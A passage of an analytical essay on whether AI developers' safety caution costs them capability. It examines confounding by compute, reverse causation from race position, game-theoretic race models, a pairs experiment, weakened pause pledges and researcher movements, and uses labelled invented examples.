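The number in front of S is now b + cd, the true effect plus the omitted-variable bias:

apparent effect = true effect + (effect of compute on capability × compute associated with one more safety point)

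We can calculate d from the five companies in the table, where each extra safety point goes with about 0.43 million more H100-equivalents. Nobody knows the other two numbers, so this example uses invented ones. It assumes that each safety point lowers a company's capability score by 3 index points and that each million H100-equivalents raises it by 15.

apparent effect = −3 + (15 × 0.43) ≈ 3.5

Suppose one company scores a point higher on safety than another. Its caution lowers its capability by 3 points, but it has 430,000 more chips, which add about 6.5. It ends up 3.5 points ahead, and an observer who ignores compute would conclude that caution had helped it. With this gap in chips, a true loss of 3 points looks like no loss or a gain whenever a million chips add at least 7 points.

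The effects are invented, not estimated. Together they imply that OpenAI should have been 12 points ahead of xAI, but in July it was 5 ahead. A straight-line relationship between compute and points is also a simplification. If each doubling of compute adds about the same number of points, an extra 100,000 chips would help xAI much more than OpenAI.

We can't tell from real scores which invented numbers are closest to the truth. If Google's July score is set at 50, the most it could have been, capability rises by about 3.2 points for each safety point across these five companies. The same slope would appear if each safety point added 3.2 capability points and compute had no effect, if safety had no effect and each million chips added 7.4 points, or if each safety point lowered capability by 3 points and each million chips added 14.4.

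### Why adjusting for compute doesn't work with five companies

The usual remedy is multiple regression, which estimates b and c together from the same data. For these five companies, again with Google at 50, it gives a gain of 5.6 capability points for each safety point and a loss of 5.5 for every million chips. Hardly anyone believes that more compute makes models worse. The result comes mostly from Google, which had a lot of compute and a low score that month, and from Anthropic, which had less compute and the highest score. In June, when Google ranked third for capability, the same calculation would have given a different result.

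The regression estimates three numbers from five companies, leaving only two degrees of freedom for estimating the error. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of a safety point runs from about −14 to +25. That range includes both a loss large enough to drop the July leader below every other company in the table and a gain larger than the gap between any two of them. The interval would be wider if the calculation accounted for uncertainty in the compute estimates.

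The value of d also depends heavily on which companies are included. It falls from 0.43 to 0.25 without xAI and rises to 0.71 without Anthropic. With the same invented effects, a true loss of 3 points would appear as a gain of 0.8 points without xAI and 7.7 without Anthropic. Five companies are too few to control for talent, export rules and release strategy as well. With two more variables, the regression would fit all five perfectly, whatever the true effects were.

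Adding more developers to the comparison would help, but only if someone estimated their compute in the same way. Epoch AI covers only the largest American developers so far. Including Chinese developers would add variety, but export controls would then be another confounder.

### Do companies behave better when they have money to spare?

Management researchers have argued for decades over whether responsible companies earn more, and they have far more companies to study than there are AI developers. Under the slack-resources hypothesis, profit leads to good conduct because companies treat workers, neighbours and the environment better when they have money left over. According to the rival "good management" theory, good conduct raises profit by improving relations with workers and customers.

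Waddock and Graves (1997), in *The Corporate Social Performance-Financial Performance Link*, tested both ideas on 469 large American companies. They measured conduct using scores from the rating firm Kinder, Lydenberg, Domini (KLD) on eight matters such as employee relations, product safety and pollution, weighted by three experts. To separate the two directions of causation, they compared profits in 1989 with conduct in 1990, and conduct in 1990 with profits in 1991, controlling for each company's size, debt and industry.

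Waddock and Graves found that companies with a higher return on assets in 1989 had better conduct scores a year later, and that companies with better scores went on to earn a higher return on assets in 1991. They called this a possible "virtuous circle", but the effects were modest. A company one standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) more profitable than average scored only about a fifth of a standard deviation better on conduct. The one-year gaps also don't show what caused what. A well-run company may be profitable and considerate every year, in which case its profits in one year would predict its conduct in the next even if they didn't fund it.

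Like the AI safety grades, the KLD ratings turn public documents and questionnaire answers about many practices into one number. The outcomes are less comparable, because profitability and a lead in technology don't necessarily go together. The correlation between return on assets and later conduct was also only 0.13, against 0.76 for compute and safety grades. If the correlation among AI developers in general were closer to 0.13, with the same spread of compute and grades, the bias in the invented example would be only about 1 point, and the true loss of 3 points would still appear as a loss of about 2. The larger bias applies to these five companies because of the compute they happen to have, and it might shrink in a bigger group.

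Later research gives some support to the slack-resources claim that profit leads to good conduct. *Slack-resources hypothesis*, a study of 624 listed American companies from 2001 to 2007, found that better financial performance led to better social performance, and that companies spent the spare money in particular areas. The evidence that good conduct raises profit is weaker. *Revisiting the corporate social performance-financial performance link* (2016), a replication by Zhao and Murrell with more companies and years, concluded that the original findings might not hold in other samples.

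### The missing research budget

McWilliams and Siegel (2000), in *Corporate social responsibility and financial performance*, argued that Waddock and Graves had left out a confounder, spending on research and development (R&D). R&D raises profit by leading to new products and cheaper processes. It may also raise conduct scores, because a cleaner factory or a safer product often begins as a research project. By the formula above, leaving out R&D exaggerates the benefit of good conduct. TIAS's *Caution* (2012), a summary by a Dutch business school, reports that when McWilliams and Siegel added R&D to the model, good conduct had a neutral effect on profit.

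R&D spending is the closest equivalent in this literature to an AI developer's compute, since both are large investments that improve the product and can also be used to make it safer. But R&D figures come from company accounts, while outsiders have to estimate compute. Controlling for a developer's whole research budget also risks adjusting too much, because the budget includes safety research, which is part of the effort whose effect the analyst wants to measure.

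A later test cast doubt on the correction. Berchicci and King (2020), in *Evidence on social and financial performance*, collected the data, controls and methods used in six well-known papers and ran 3,200 combinations of them on a sample of 2,024 companies. Adding R&D did not remove the link between conduct and profit. The McWilliams and Siegel model produced one of the strongest positive results, although Berchicci and King used a continuous conduct score where the original had sorted companies into two groups.

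The choice of comparison mattered much more. When Berchicci and King compared companies with one another, the link was usually positive. When they compared each company only with itself in other years, fewer than 1% of the models gave a positive estimate, and none of those was statistically significant. The rest gave negative estimates, though only about 6% of all these models gave a significantly negative one. Lasting differences between companies, such as good managers or a strong brand, probably explain much of the positive link found by comparing companies with one another.

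The table of AI developers compares different companies, so it is open to the same error. Following each developer over time would remove the influence of anything that stays constant, perhaps including its founders' beliefs. It would not remove the influence of compute, which can change greatly. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute grew about 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025. To account for it, an analyst would still need good yearly figures for each company's chips.

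### Money and accidents

Conduct ratings depend on what companies disclose and what raters value. Accidents are harder to hide, so they are a better test of whether money makes companies safer. That link is the first step in the argument that compute and capital increase both safety effort and capability, so it needs evidence too, even though accidents can't show whether safety slows a company down.

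Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, studied 35 American airlines from 1957 to 1986. Her model estimated each airline's accident rate from its profit margin in the previous year, flight length, experience and operating conditions. Using the previous year's margin matters because accidents are expensive, so low profit in the same year could be a result of accidents rather than a cause. An airline with a margin one standard deviation higher (7.6 percentage points) had about 7.4% fewer accidents. At the rates of the early 1980s, that meant 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42.

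This main result just missed the usual 5% threshold for significance. But the link became larger and more precise when Rose compared each airline with its own average. That makes it less likely that good management explains both profits and safety, and more likely that money itself affects safety.

The effect seemed to be strongest among small airlines, and Rose found no clear link between profit and accidents for the largest ones. The accident data were too thin to prove that the groups differed, but records of less serious incidents from 1981 to 1986 confirmed the difference. A profit margin one percentage point higher went with 4% to 8% fewer reported incidents at small airlines and slightly more at large ones. Rose warned that incident reports can mislead, because a safety-conscious airline may report more of its problems. Counts of the test failures that AI companies publish about themselves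 have the same problem.

If AI developers resemble airlines, spare money may explain little of the difference in caution between OpenAI and Google, because both can easily afford a safety team. It would explain more of the difference between them and a small developer. But size may be a poor guide to spare resources in AI, because even the largest developers are short of chips. Airlines also had to meet detailed federal safety standards, which may be why the biggest carriers varied so little in safety. AI developers face much looser rules, so their safety effort can vary more with their budgets.

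The relationship may not be a straight line, either. BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates* describes a later study by Madsen of 133 American airlines between 1990 and 2007. Accidents were more likely when an airline's profits were close to its target than when they were well above or below it. Managers who can just reach a target by cutting costs may be more tempted to cut back on safety than managers who have already passed it or have no hope of reaching it. If the same is true of AI developers, knowing how much money each one has would not be enough to predict its caution.

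### Sudden changes in cash

The best evidence that money affects safety comes from events that gave some companies more cash, or less, for reasons unrelated to their safety. *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016) matched government records of workplace injuries to the finances of 2,251 American companies from 2002 to 2009. Companies with more cash flow had fewer injuries, but this link disappeared when the researchers compared each workplace only with itself over time, which suggests that lasting differences between companies had produced it. Debt was still linked to injuries in that comparison. When a company's ratio of debt to assets rose by one standard deviation, injuries the next year were 5.6% higher than the average rate.

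Cohn and Wardlaw then used three events. In 2004 Congress let companies bring foreign profits home at a tax rate of 5.25% instead of 35%, which gave a windfall to companies with profits abroad. In the financial crisis that began in 2007, companies whose debts happened to fall due had to find cash when lenders had almost stopped lending. Changes in the oil price gave oil companies more or less money to spend on their other businesses. For each event, the researchers paired affected workplaces with similar unaffected ones and compared how their injury rates changed.

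A one-standard-deviation increase in cash flow would cut injuries by an estimated 8.7% based on the tax holiday, 11.9% based on the crisis and 8.4% based on oil prices. Each experiment had weaknesses. The oil study relied on 150 affected workplaces belonging to only 19 companies. In the crisis study, injury rates in the two groups were already following different trends before the crisis. When the researchers paired workplaces only within the same industry, the tax-holiday estimate stayed the same size but was no longer statistically significant in one of their two models. Cohn and Wardlaw argue that a single hidden cause would be unlikely to produce matching results in three unrelated events, which is a fair reason to believe the general finding more than any one estimate.

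Their explanation applies fairly well to AI. Safety spending pays off slowly, and its benefits are hard to show to investors because serious accidents are rare, so a company short of money is likely to cut it early. An AI developer short of chips has a similar reason to cut safety tests before training runs. The effect sizes are harder to apply, because an almost threefold gap in compute, like the one between OpenAI and xAI, is far outside anything these studies measured, and AI has no agreed count of harms to use in place of injuries.

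These events have no close match in AI so far. Oil prices rose for reasons that had nothing to do with safety in an oil company's other workplaces, but investors and customers give money to AI developers largely because the developers' models are good. Anthropic rented Colossus 1 to meet demand for models that were already successful, so a later change in its safety effort could reflect its new chips, its stronger position or both.

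## How a company's position in the race changes its caution

A company's position in the race can change its caution even if its budget stays the same. A developer well ahead of its rivals can spend a month on extra tests and still release first, while a trailing developer may skip the tests to catch up. A better model can also be more dangerous, so a company that follows its own safety policy has to add safeguards as its models improve. Both are forms of reverse causation, and either can distort an estimate of how much caution slows a developer.

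### Safeguards that better models trigger

Several developers' safety policies tie precautions to what a model can do. Each developer lists dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, tests each new model for them, and applies stricter safeguards once a model crosses a threshold.

Suppose two companies adopt the same policy and one of them is six months ahead. The leader crosses the policy's threshold first, so for the next six months it has stricter safeguards, more tests and perhaps a delayed release, while its rival has none of these. Neither company is more cautious by temperament, since each would treat the same model the same way. But a comparison made during those six months would make the leader look more careful than its rival, and would understate how much caution slows a company down.

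Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos, which can find security flaws, may partly reflect the company's position in the race. A rival whose best model lacked that ability had no comparable release to withhold, so the fact that it withheld nothing is weak evidence of how careful it would have been.

An analyst could reduce this error by comparing companies at the same level of capability instead of on the same date, recording which safeguards each company applied when its best model first reached a given score. A company that reached Mythos's level a few months later and released its model at once would then count as less careful. The comparison would still be imperfect, because a later developer can copy safeguards that the first one had to invent. Laws that bind only large developers would also distort the comparison, since a growing company takes on new duties whatever its attitude to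 risk.

### A worked example with effects in both directions

An invented example shows how far this kind of feedback can distort a comparison. Let L be a company's lead in months and C its caution, measured in arbitrary units. Each affects the other:

L = −0.5C + e

C = 0.5L + u

Each unit of caution reduces the lead by half a month, and each month of lead adds half a unit of caution. The term e covers everything else that affects the lead, such as luck in research, and has a variance (a measure of spread) of 4. The term u covers everything else that affects caution, such as the founders' beliefs, and has a variance of 1. Because e and u are unrelated, this example has no confounder.

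Putting the second equation into the first gives 1.25L = e − 0.5u, and therefore:

L = 0.8e − 0.4u

C = 0.4e + 0.8u

An analyst who fits a straight line to data on many such companies gets a slope equal to the covariance of L and C (how much they vary together) divided by the variance of C:

covariance = (0.8 × 0.4 × 4) − (0.4 × 0.8 × 1) = 0.96

variance of C = (0.4² × 4) + (0.8² × 1) = 1.28

slope = 0.96 / 1.28 = 0.75

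Each unit of caution appears to add three-quarters of a month to a company's lead, although it actually removes half a month. Good luck in research raises a company's lead, which then raises its caution, so the two rise together. An unusually cautious founder raises caution and lowers the lead, but luck varies more than founders' caution in this example, so the estimated effect is positive. A larger sample would not correct this error.

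If a is the effect of the lead on caution and b is the effect of caution on the lead, the general formula is:

slope = (a × variance of e + b × variance of u) / (a² × variance of e + variance of u)

The true effect of caution, b, is −0.5 in every row of this table.

| Effect of one month of lead on caution | Variance of e | Variance of u | Fitted slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | 4 | 1 | +0.75 |
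| +0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| +0.5 | 1 | 4 | −0.35 |
| 0 | 4 | 1 | −0.5 |
| −0.5 | 4 | 1 | −1.25 |

In the last row, leaders become less cautious and companies that fall behind become more cautious, which makes caution appear to set a company back more than twice as much as it does. The direction of the error therefore depends on how companies react to their position.

Comparing last year's caution with this year's lead doesn't necessarily solve the problem, because a lasting strength, such as excellent researchers, can keep a company both ahead and cautious. The one-year gaps in Waddock and Graves's study had the same limitation.

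A natural experiment that changes u alone can measure the true effect, which a ranking of companies fails to do. Suppose an outside event raises u by 1 for some companies without changing e. Their leads fall by 0.4 months. Their caution rises by only 0.8, because losing part of their lead makes them a little less careful. Dividing −0.4 by 0.8 gives the true effect, −0.5.

### What race models predict about leaders and laggards

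Game theorists have modeled how a competitor's position in a race would affect the level of caution it chooses. These models usually assume that caution slows a competitor down, so they can't test whether it does. But they give reasons to expect a company's lead to affect its caution in a particular way.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is its probability of avoiding disaster. The model also includes "enmity", which is 0 if a team doesn't mind who wins and 1 if it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

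In this model, when every team knows the others' capabilities, the leading team's safety level equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With enmity of 0.5, a team with a lead of 0.4 chooses a safety level of 0.8. A team with a lead of only 0.1 chooses 0.2 and accepts an 80% chance of disaster.

The result is more striking when each team knows only its own capability. Each team's safety level is then its capability divided by 1 + e(n − 1), where n is the number of teams and e is enmity. With two teams and enmity of 1, that is half its capability. A team with capability 1.2 chooses a safety level of 0.6 and scores 0.6, while a team with capability 0.8 chooses 0.4 and scores 0.4. The more careful team wins by 0.2, but would have won by 0.4 if it had been only as careful as its rival. A line fitted to these scores would show each unit of safety adding one point, although in the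 model each unit subtracts one.

If the teams don't know even their own capability, they all choose the same safety level, and position has no effect on caution. This feedback therefore requires companies to have some idea of where they stand, and it also depends on how much a small lead matters. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) found that races are usually more dangerous when a slight performance advantage greatly improves the chance of winning.

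A competitor that is far behind may be more cautious than one that is close to the leader. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that can deploy a risky technology now or wait until they understand it better. A state that is far behind waits because it has little chance of winning even if it takes more risks. A state that is close behind a bitter rival may gamble, and its willingness to gamble can push the leader into taking more risks too. If AI companies behave similarly, the least careful ones will be just behind the leaders. Rankings of frontier developers include these close followers but leave out the distant ones, so the effect of position on caution could bias such rankings more than it would bias a comparison of all developers.

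In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh model a leader and a follower that each choose how fast to develop, from zero to full speed, while safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate. Disaster becomes possible whenever the leading firm's capability exceeds that knowledge. In what they call the pacing equilibrium, the follower always races. The leader may slow down until the follower catches up, after which both advance only as fast as safety knowledge does.

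In one of their examples, the leader starts at 0.20 and the follower at 0.10. Safety knowledge also starts at 0.20 and advances at half of full speed. The leader keeps to that pace while the follower goes at full speed, so the gap closes after 0.2 units of time. The leader loses its entire lead by being careful, since it would have stayed 0.10 ahead if both had gone at full speed. But until the gap closes, the careful firm is still ahead, so a snapshot would make caution look harmless.

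The leader doesn't always slow down in this model. When safety knowledge is far behind, waiting for it would mean giving up too much growth, so the leader keeps racing. The firms' behavior also depends on the danger of racing, which Fudenberg and Koh summarize in one number, the effective hazard. Let α be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit, β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it, and g the speed of safety knowledge as a fraction of full speed. The firms can't sustain pacing if the effective hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), and constant racing is no longer an equilibrium if it is above (1 − g)α. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the two limits are 0.5 and 1.

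Between those limits, the firms could either race or pace, depending on what each expects the other to do. At a hazard of 0.9, a leader whose rival will never slow earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit if it slows down temporarily and 0.3448 if it races from the start. It therefore races, although both firms would be better off if both paced. Two companies in the same position and facing the same danger could differ in caution because they have different beliefs about their rivals.

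The number of rivals may matter as much as a company's place among them. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. As more firms enter, each puts a larger share into speed. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though they expect artificial general intelligence to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explained in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that this happens because a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

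This complicates studies that follow one company over several years. When a strong new rival appears, the company's lead shrinks and its caution may fall too. A researcher who overlooks the rival might conclude that the company lost its lead because it became less careful. The model also complicates the idea that spare money makes developers safer. In the model, extra resources for each firm always speed up development, but they can raise or lower the risk, depending on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number.

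### An experiment with pairs of players

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han tested how people behave in a race of this kind. They paired participants recruited online. Each player ran an imaginary technology company and chose between Safe and Unsafe development in every round. A safe choice moved the company forward 1 step and an unsafe choice 1.5 steps. Players could see their opponent's previous choice, progress and accumulated risk.

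Unsafe choices also earned more immediately. If both players chose Safe, each earned 1 unit, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. The game lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

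A winner could still lose everything earned in the game. The chance was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in six of nine rounds had a 40% chance of losing everything. Losers faced no such risk, so an unsafe choice put a trailing player's earnings at risk only if that player went on to win or tie.

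Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered their hypotheses, publishing them before collecting data so that they couldn't fit them to the results. They expected players to be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but the two groups chose Unsafe almost equally often, in 56.4% and 55.8% of decisions after the first round. They also expected a player's general appetite for risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, to predict unsafe play, but it didn't.

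The researchers added the 10% group later, after early results differed from their model's predictions. This group chose Unsafe 64.0% of the time, significantly more often than the other two groups in a simple comparison. But 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group, and the groups played months apart. In regressions that controlled for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk, the differences between the groups were not statistically significant.

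The main findings come from exploratory analyses that the researchers chose after the preregistered hypotheses had failed. The analyses used 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The clearest pattern was imitation. A player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just chosen it.

The evidence on the effect of falling behind is much weaker than the paper's title suggests. The table gives the estimated change in the log-odds of an unsafe choice for each step a player was ahead. A negative number means players took fewer risks when ahead and more when behind.

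| Analysis | Change for each step ahead | Significant at 5%? |
|---|---|---|
| All situations | +0.106 | No |
| All situations, allowing for first-round choice | +0.065 | No |
| After both players chose Safe | −0.238 | No (p = 0.113) |
| After both players chose Safe, allowing for first-round choice | −0.296 | Yes (p = 0.048) |

In the only significant result, each step behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third after a round in which both players had been safe. When the player had just chosen Unsafe and the opponent Safe, the same analysis gives an estimate of about +0.17, in the opposite direction. A p-value of 0.048 in one of several exploratory analyses justifies another experiment, but it is not strong evidence of a general tendency.

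The rules of the game may explain why the sign changes. Both players in a pair play the same number of rounds, and each extra unsafe choice puts a player half a step ahead, so a player who is behind must have chosen Unsafe less often than the opponent. Habitually reckless players tend to be ahead and to keep choosing Unsafe, which pushes the estimate up. Fear of falling behind pushes it down. The first-round choice is a rough measure of habit, and the estimate becomes more negative when the analysis controls for it. The experiment has the same problem as the comparison of real companies, because the players' caution also determined their position. Giving some players a head start at random would solve this problem.

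The same arithmetic explains why winners chose Unsafe more often on average than losers. A player could get ahead only by choosing Unsafe more often. This gap would therefore have appeared however people behaved, so it is not evidence that real developers win by cutting corners.

The researchers also simulated a population of players who copy successful strategies. With a maximum risk of 10%, the most successful strategy was to choose Unsafe every time. At 60% it was to start with Unsafe and then copy the opponent, and at 90% it was to start with Safe and then copy the opponent. The simulation matched the real players best when success had very little influence on which strategies spread, a sign that the real players' choices were noisy.

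An experiment in which people play for a few pounds can show that a tendency exists, but not how strong it is in a company with a board, investors and a reputation. As Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge, the game was short and simple, and its risks affected only the player who took them, whereas an AI accident could harm everyone. Every participant had a rival under the same rules, so the experiment can't show that competition itself makes people less careful. Companies also know less about their rivals than the players did, because they can read a rival's published policy but usually can't see how much testing it does. Imitation is therefore the better supported of the two main patterns, but it may be weaker between companies that can't observe each other well.

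### Pause pledges that depend on rivals

AI executives have said that their caution depends on what competitors do. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, replied "I think so." Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world, but said it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". After Amodei called for pacing frontier AI development that September, Hassabis, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI soon voiced support.

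Some companies had promised to stop on their own if their systems approached specified danger thresholds. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers said Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta were "moving the goalposts" by retreating from these pledges, and that this had undermined safety frameworks across the industry.

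Anthropic's stated reason is that if it paused alone, developers with weaker protections would set the pace. The reviewers object that a safety threshold loses much of its value if the company can change the rule when a model gets close to it. Both could be right, because a lone pause might do little for safety and the promise to make one might still have been the strictest part of the policy. Axios points out that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on AI risk and that several reviewers share its concerns, which is a reason to treat their judgment of the changes with care. But Anthropic's own explanation confirms that it takes rivals into account.

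The weakened pledges are less informative about whether leaders are more careful than laggards. Anthropic and OpenAI, which had the two best models in July, weakened their pledges just as Meta and Google did. This fits the idea that only trailing companies give up caution less well than it fits the model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which a leader takes few precautions when its lead is very small. Anthropic led OpenAI by a single point.

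A company could also weaken its safety promises because its own models had improved, even if its rivals had stood still. A promise to stop at a danger threshold is easy to keep while a company's models are far below the threshold, and harder as they approach it. The same improvement would trigger stricter safeguards under the company's policy. Progress would then appear to make the company more careful if an analyst measured caution by safeguards, and less careful if they measured it by pledges.

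A firm can respond rationally to danger by pausing only if its rivals do. *Racing to Ruin* models a race in which a firm that stops can't start again. When the risk is high relative to the profit from further progress, each firm prefers to stop only if its rival does too. If firms can immediately see each other stop, they avoid the worst outcomes. If they find out after a delay, each would prefer to stop second, and if the delay is very long, both may keep racing until disaster strikes.

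Models differ on how much one company's restraint would influence the others. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, competitors slow down if a company can convincingly commit to more caution. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) finds only a limited response. In its example, three equal companies each spend half of their compute on making models more capable. If one cuts that share to 0.06%, the level that would be best for all three together, the other two cut theirs only to 35%. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction that a rule binding all three would achieve.

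Gan's formula for development time also implies that the careful company would take 69 months to reach the end of the period that the model covers, while its rivals would take about 20. This gap of about four years isn't an estimate of how much caution would slow a real developer, because most of the model's inputs come from a published scenario or are Gan's own assumptions. The three companies also start from the same position, so the model can't show how a leader and a laggard would differ.

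The rivals' response also depends on the size of the commercial prize. When the race is nearly even, companies in Gan's model respond to a rival's restraint by slowing down if the prize is large compared with what each would earn anyway, and by speeding up if it is smaller. Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed. In the model, each company would have as much reason to race as before.

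Companies can respond only to what they know about their rivals, and much of that is out of date. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a firm can secretly speed up until it deploys the resulting model. If deployment takes six months and safety knowledge advances at half of full speed, the firm can gain the equivalent of three months of full-speed progress before its rival finds out. A longer delay makes pacing harder to sustain. A company's caution may therefore depend on its private estimate of its position. An analyst who uses public rankings to correct for reverse causation could be measuring a different lead from the one the company was responding to.

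## Talent, founding beliefs and customers

Two companies with equal compute and the same place in the race can still differ in who works for them and who buys from them. An analyst should compare only companies with equally good researchers if the researchers demanded the caution, but not if they joined because the company was already cautious.

### Two explanations for the same figures

Suppose a developer adds one unit of safety effort. This diverts staff and chips from capability research, which lowers its best model's score on a benchmark by 3 points. But the developer's reputation for care attracts researchers who would otherwise have gone elsewhere, and they raise the score by 2 points. The total effect is −3 + 2 = −1. Talent is a mediator here, so an analyst who compares the developer only with companies that have equally good researchers leaves out the 2-point gain and finds a loss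 of 3 points instead of 1.

Now suppose caution doesn't attract researchers. Strong researchers joined a developer for another reason, such as its location, and made its model 2 points better. They also pressed for one more unit of safety work, which made the model 3 points worse. The developer again ends up 1 point behind a company with weaker researchers and less safety work. This time talent is a confounder, and the analyst has to adjust for it to find the true effect of safety work.

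| What happened | Gap before adjusting for talent | Gap after adjusting | True effect of caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caution attracted the researchers | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| The researchers demanded caution | −1 | −3 | −3 |

The observed gaps are the same in both rows, so more data of the same kind would not help an analyst choose between them. Hiring dates might help, since a researcher who joined years before a company adopted a safety practice probably didn't come because of it. If some companies fit one row and some fit the other, the average effect across them lies between −1 and −3.

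Some analysts may want to measure only the direct effect of safety effort, a loss of 3 points, and exclude its benefit to recruitment. Adjusting for talent can still mislead them, because a company without a safety mission can get the same researchers by paying more. If two companies have equally good staff and only one relied on its mission to recruit, the other probably had more money, which also buys chips. That extra money would widen the gap beyond 3 points, and the analyst would wrongly attribute the whole gap to caution.

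The effect on the lead also depends on where the recruits come from. If they leave the rival against which the lead is measured, and were worth 2 points there too, the lead changes by −3 + 2 + 2 = +1. The careful developer's model is weaker than it would have been without the safety effort, but its lead is bigger. That gain lasts only as long as the rival is less attractive to such people. Amodei's "race to the top" depends on rivals copying safety practices, which would tend to end the recruiting advantage that he counts among the rewards.

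### Where researchers have gone

SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks the careers of technology workers, published some of the few comparable figures in its *State of Talent Report* (2025). At Anthropic, 80% of employees were still there at the end of their second year, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. Engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to move the other way.

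These figures fit the idea that a safety mission attracts and keeps people, but they don't show why anyone moved. Google DeepMind kept nearly as many of its staff as Anthropic did, but received a lower safety grade than Anthropic a year later. Anthropic was also growing fast, which gave it more jobs to offer and its employees a financial reason to stay. Zarkesh (2026) wrote in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, published in November, that few people leave Anthropic. This is the informed impression of someone who joined in October 2024, led a research infrastructure team and quit about three months before writing.

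The best-known departures over safety happened at OpenAI in 2024. A year earlier the company had set up a "Superalignment" team to work out how to control AI much smarter than people, and had promised it 20% of the compute it had secured by then. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike said publicly that safety had come second to products and that the team had struggled to get compute. He soon joined Anthropic. In August Kokotajlo told *Fortune* that OpenAI's staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence had fallen from about 30 to about 16. In October OpenAI disbanded another team, which had advised it on its readiness for such systems.

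OpenAI's sudden loss of safety staff is hard to use as a test of whether a company speeds up when it does less safety work, because the staff left over disagreements with the company's priorities. If OpenAI's leaders had decided to put products first, that decision could have driven out the safety researchers and also sped up the products, without either change causing the other. The timing is also unclear, because Leike's complaint about compute suggests that safety effort had fallen before anyone resigned.

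The effect is also hard to detect. OpenAI had more than a thousand employees, so having 14 fewer safety researchers freed very little of its payroll for other work. It also lost capability researchers, including Sutskever, its chief scientist. And because Leike went to Anthropic, a comparison between the two companies would count his move as both a loss for OpenAI and a gain for Anthropic.

Meta's recruiting in 2025 is more useful evidence, because its offers had little to do with how careful the other companies were. Meta was building a new "superintelligence" lab, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta disputed that such offers were typical. In a memo that June, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, named 11 recruits, including seven from OpenAI and one from Anthropic.

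A study of these moves with good records could estimate how much capability a company loses when researchers leave, the number missing from the recruitment example. It could also test how much employees value a safety mission. If Meta made the same offers at OpenAI and Anthropic, and more people refused at Anthropic, the pay they turned down would put a minimum value on whatever kept them there. The memo doesn't allow that comparison because it lists only the people who accepted. Nobody outside Meta knows how many offers it made at each company, and OpenAI had more staff to approach.

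The later standings don't show how much the recruits contributed either. Meta ranked third among developers in September 2026, but it had also spent heavily on chips and data centres since hiring them.

More recent resignations support the idea that researchers can demand caution as well as respond to it. *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reproduces a note by Jacob Coxon, who had worked for three years at OpenAI and Anthropic on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. Coxon wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that others had resigned from AI companies with similar warnings, but that this time important staff who stayed at Anthropic publicly endorsed the concern.

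Coxon's job was to make models more capable, so the resignation was not an attempt by safety staff to defend their own budget. Neglecting safety might harm a company by driving away people like Coxon. Two public resignations, Coxon's and Zarkesh's, are far too few to estimate how large that harm is.

Transfers within a company would be better evidence than resignations of safety effort's direct effect on capability work. Zarkesh writes that Anthropic recently moved a substantial number of capability researchers to safety work. If the company published how many people it moved, when, and from which projects, outsiders could check whether those projects slowed compared with similar ones that kept their staff.

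### Founders who expected powerful AI early

A company's talent and its caution may both stem from its founders' beliefs. Founders who expected powerful AI before most of their colleagues did had reason to spend heavily on large models and to worry about them. Their companies would then have better models and more safety staff even if the safety work did nothing for the models. A comparison that ignored these beliefs would make caution look more helpful than it is.

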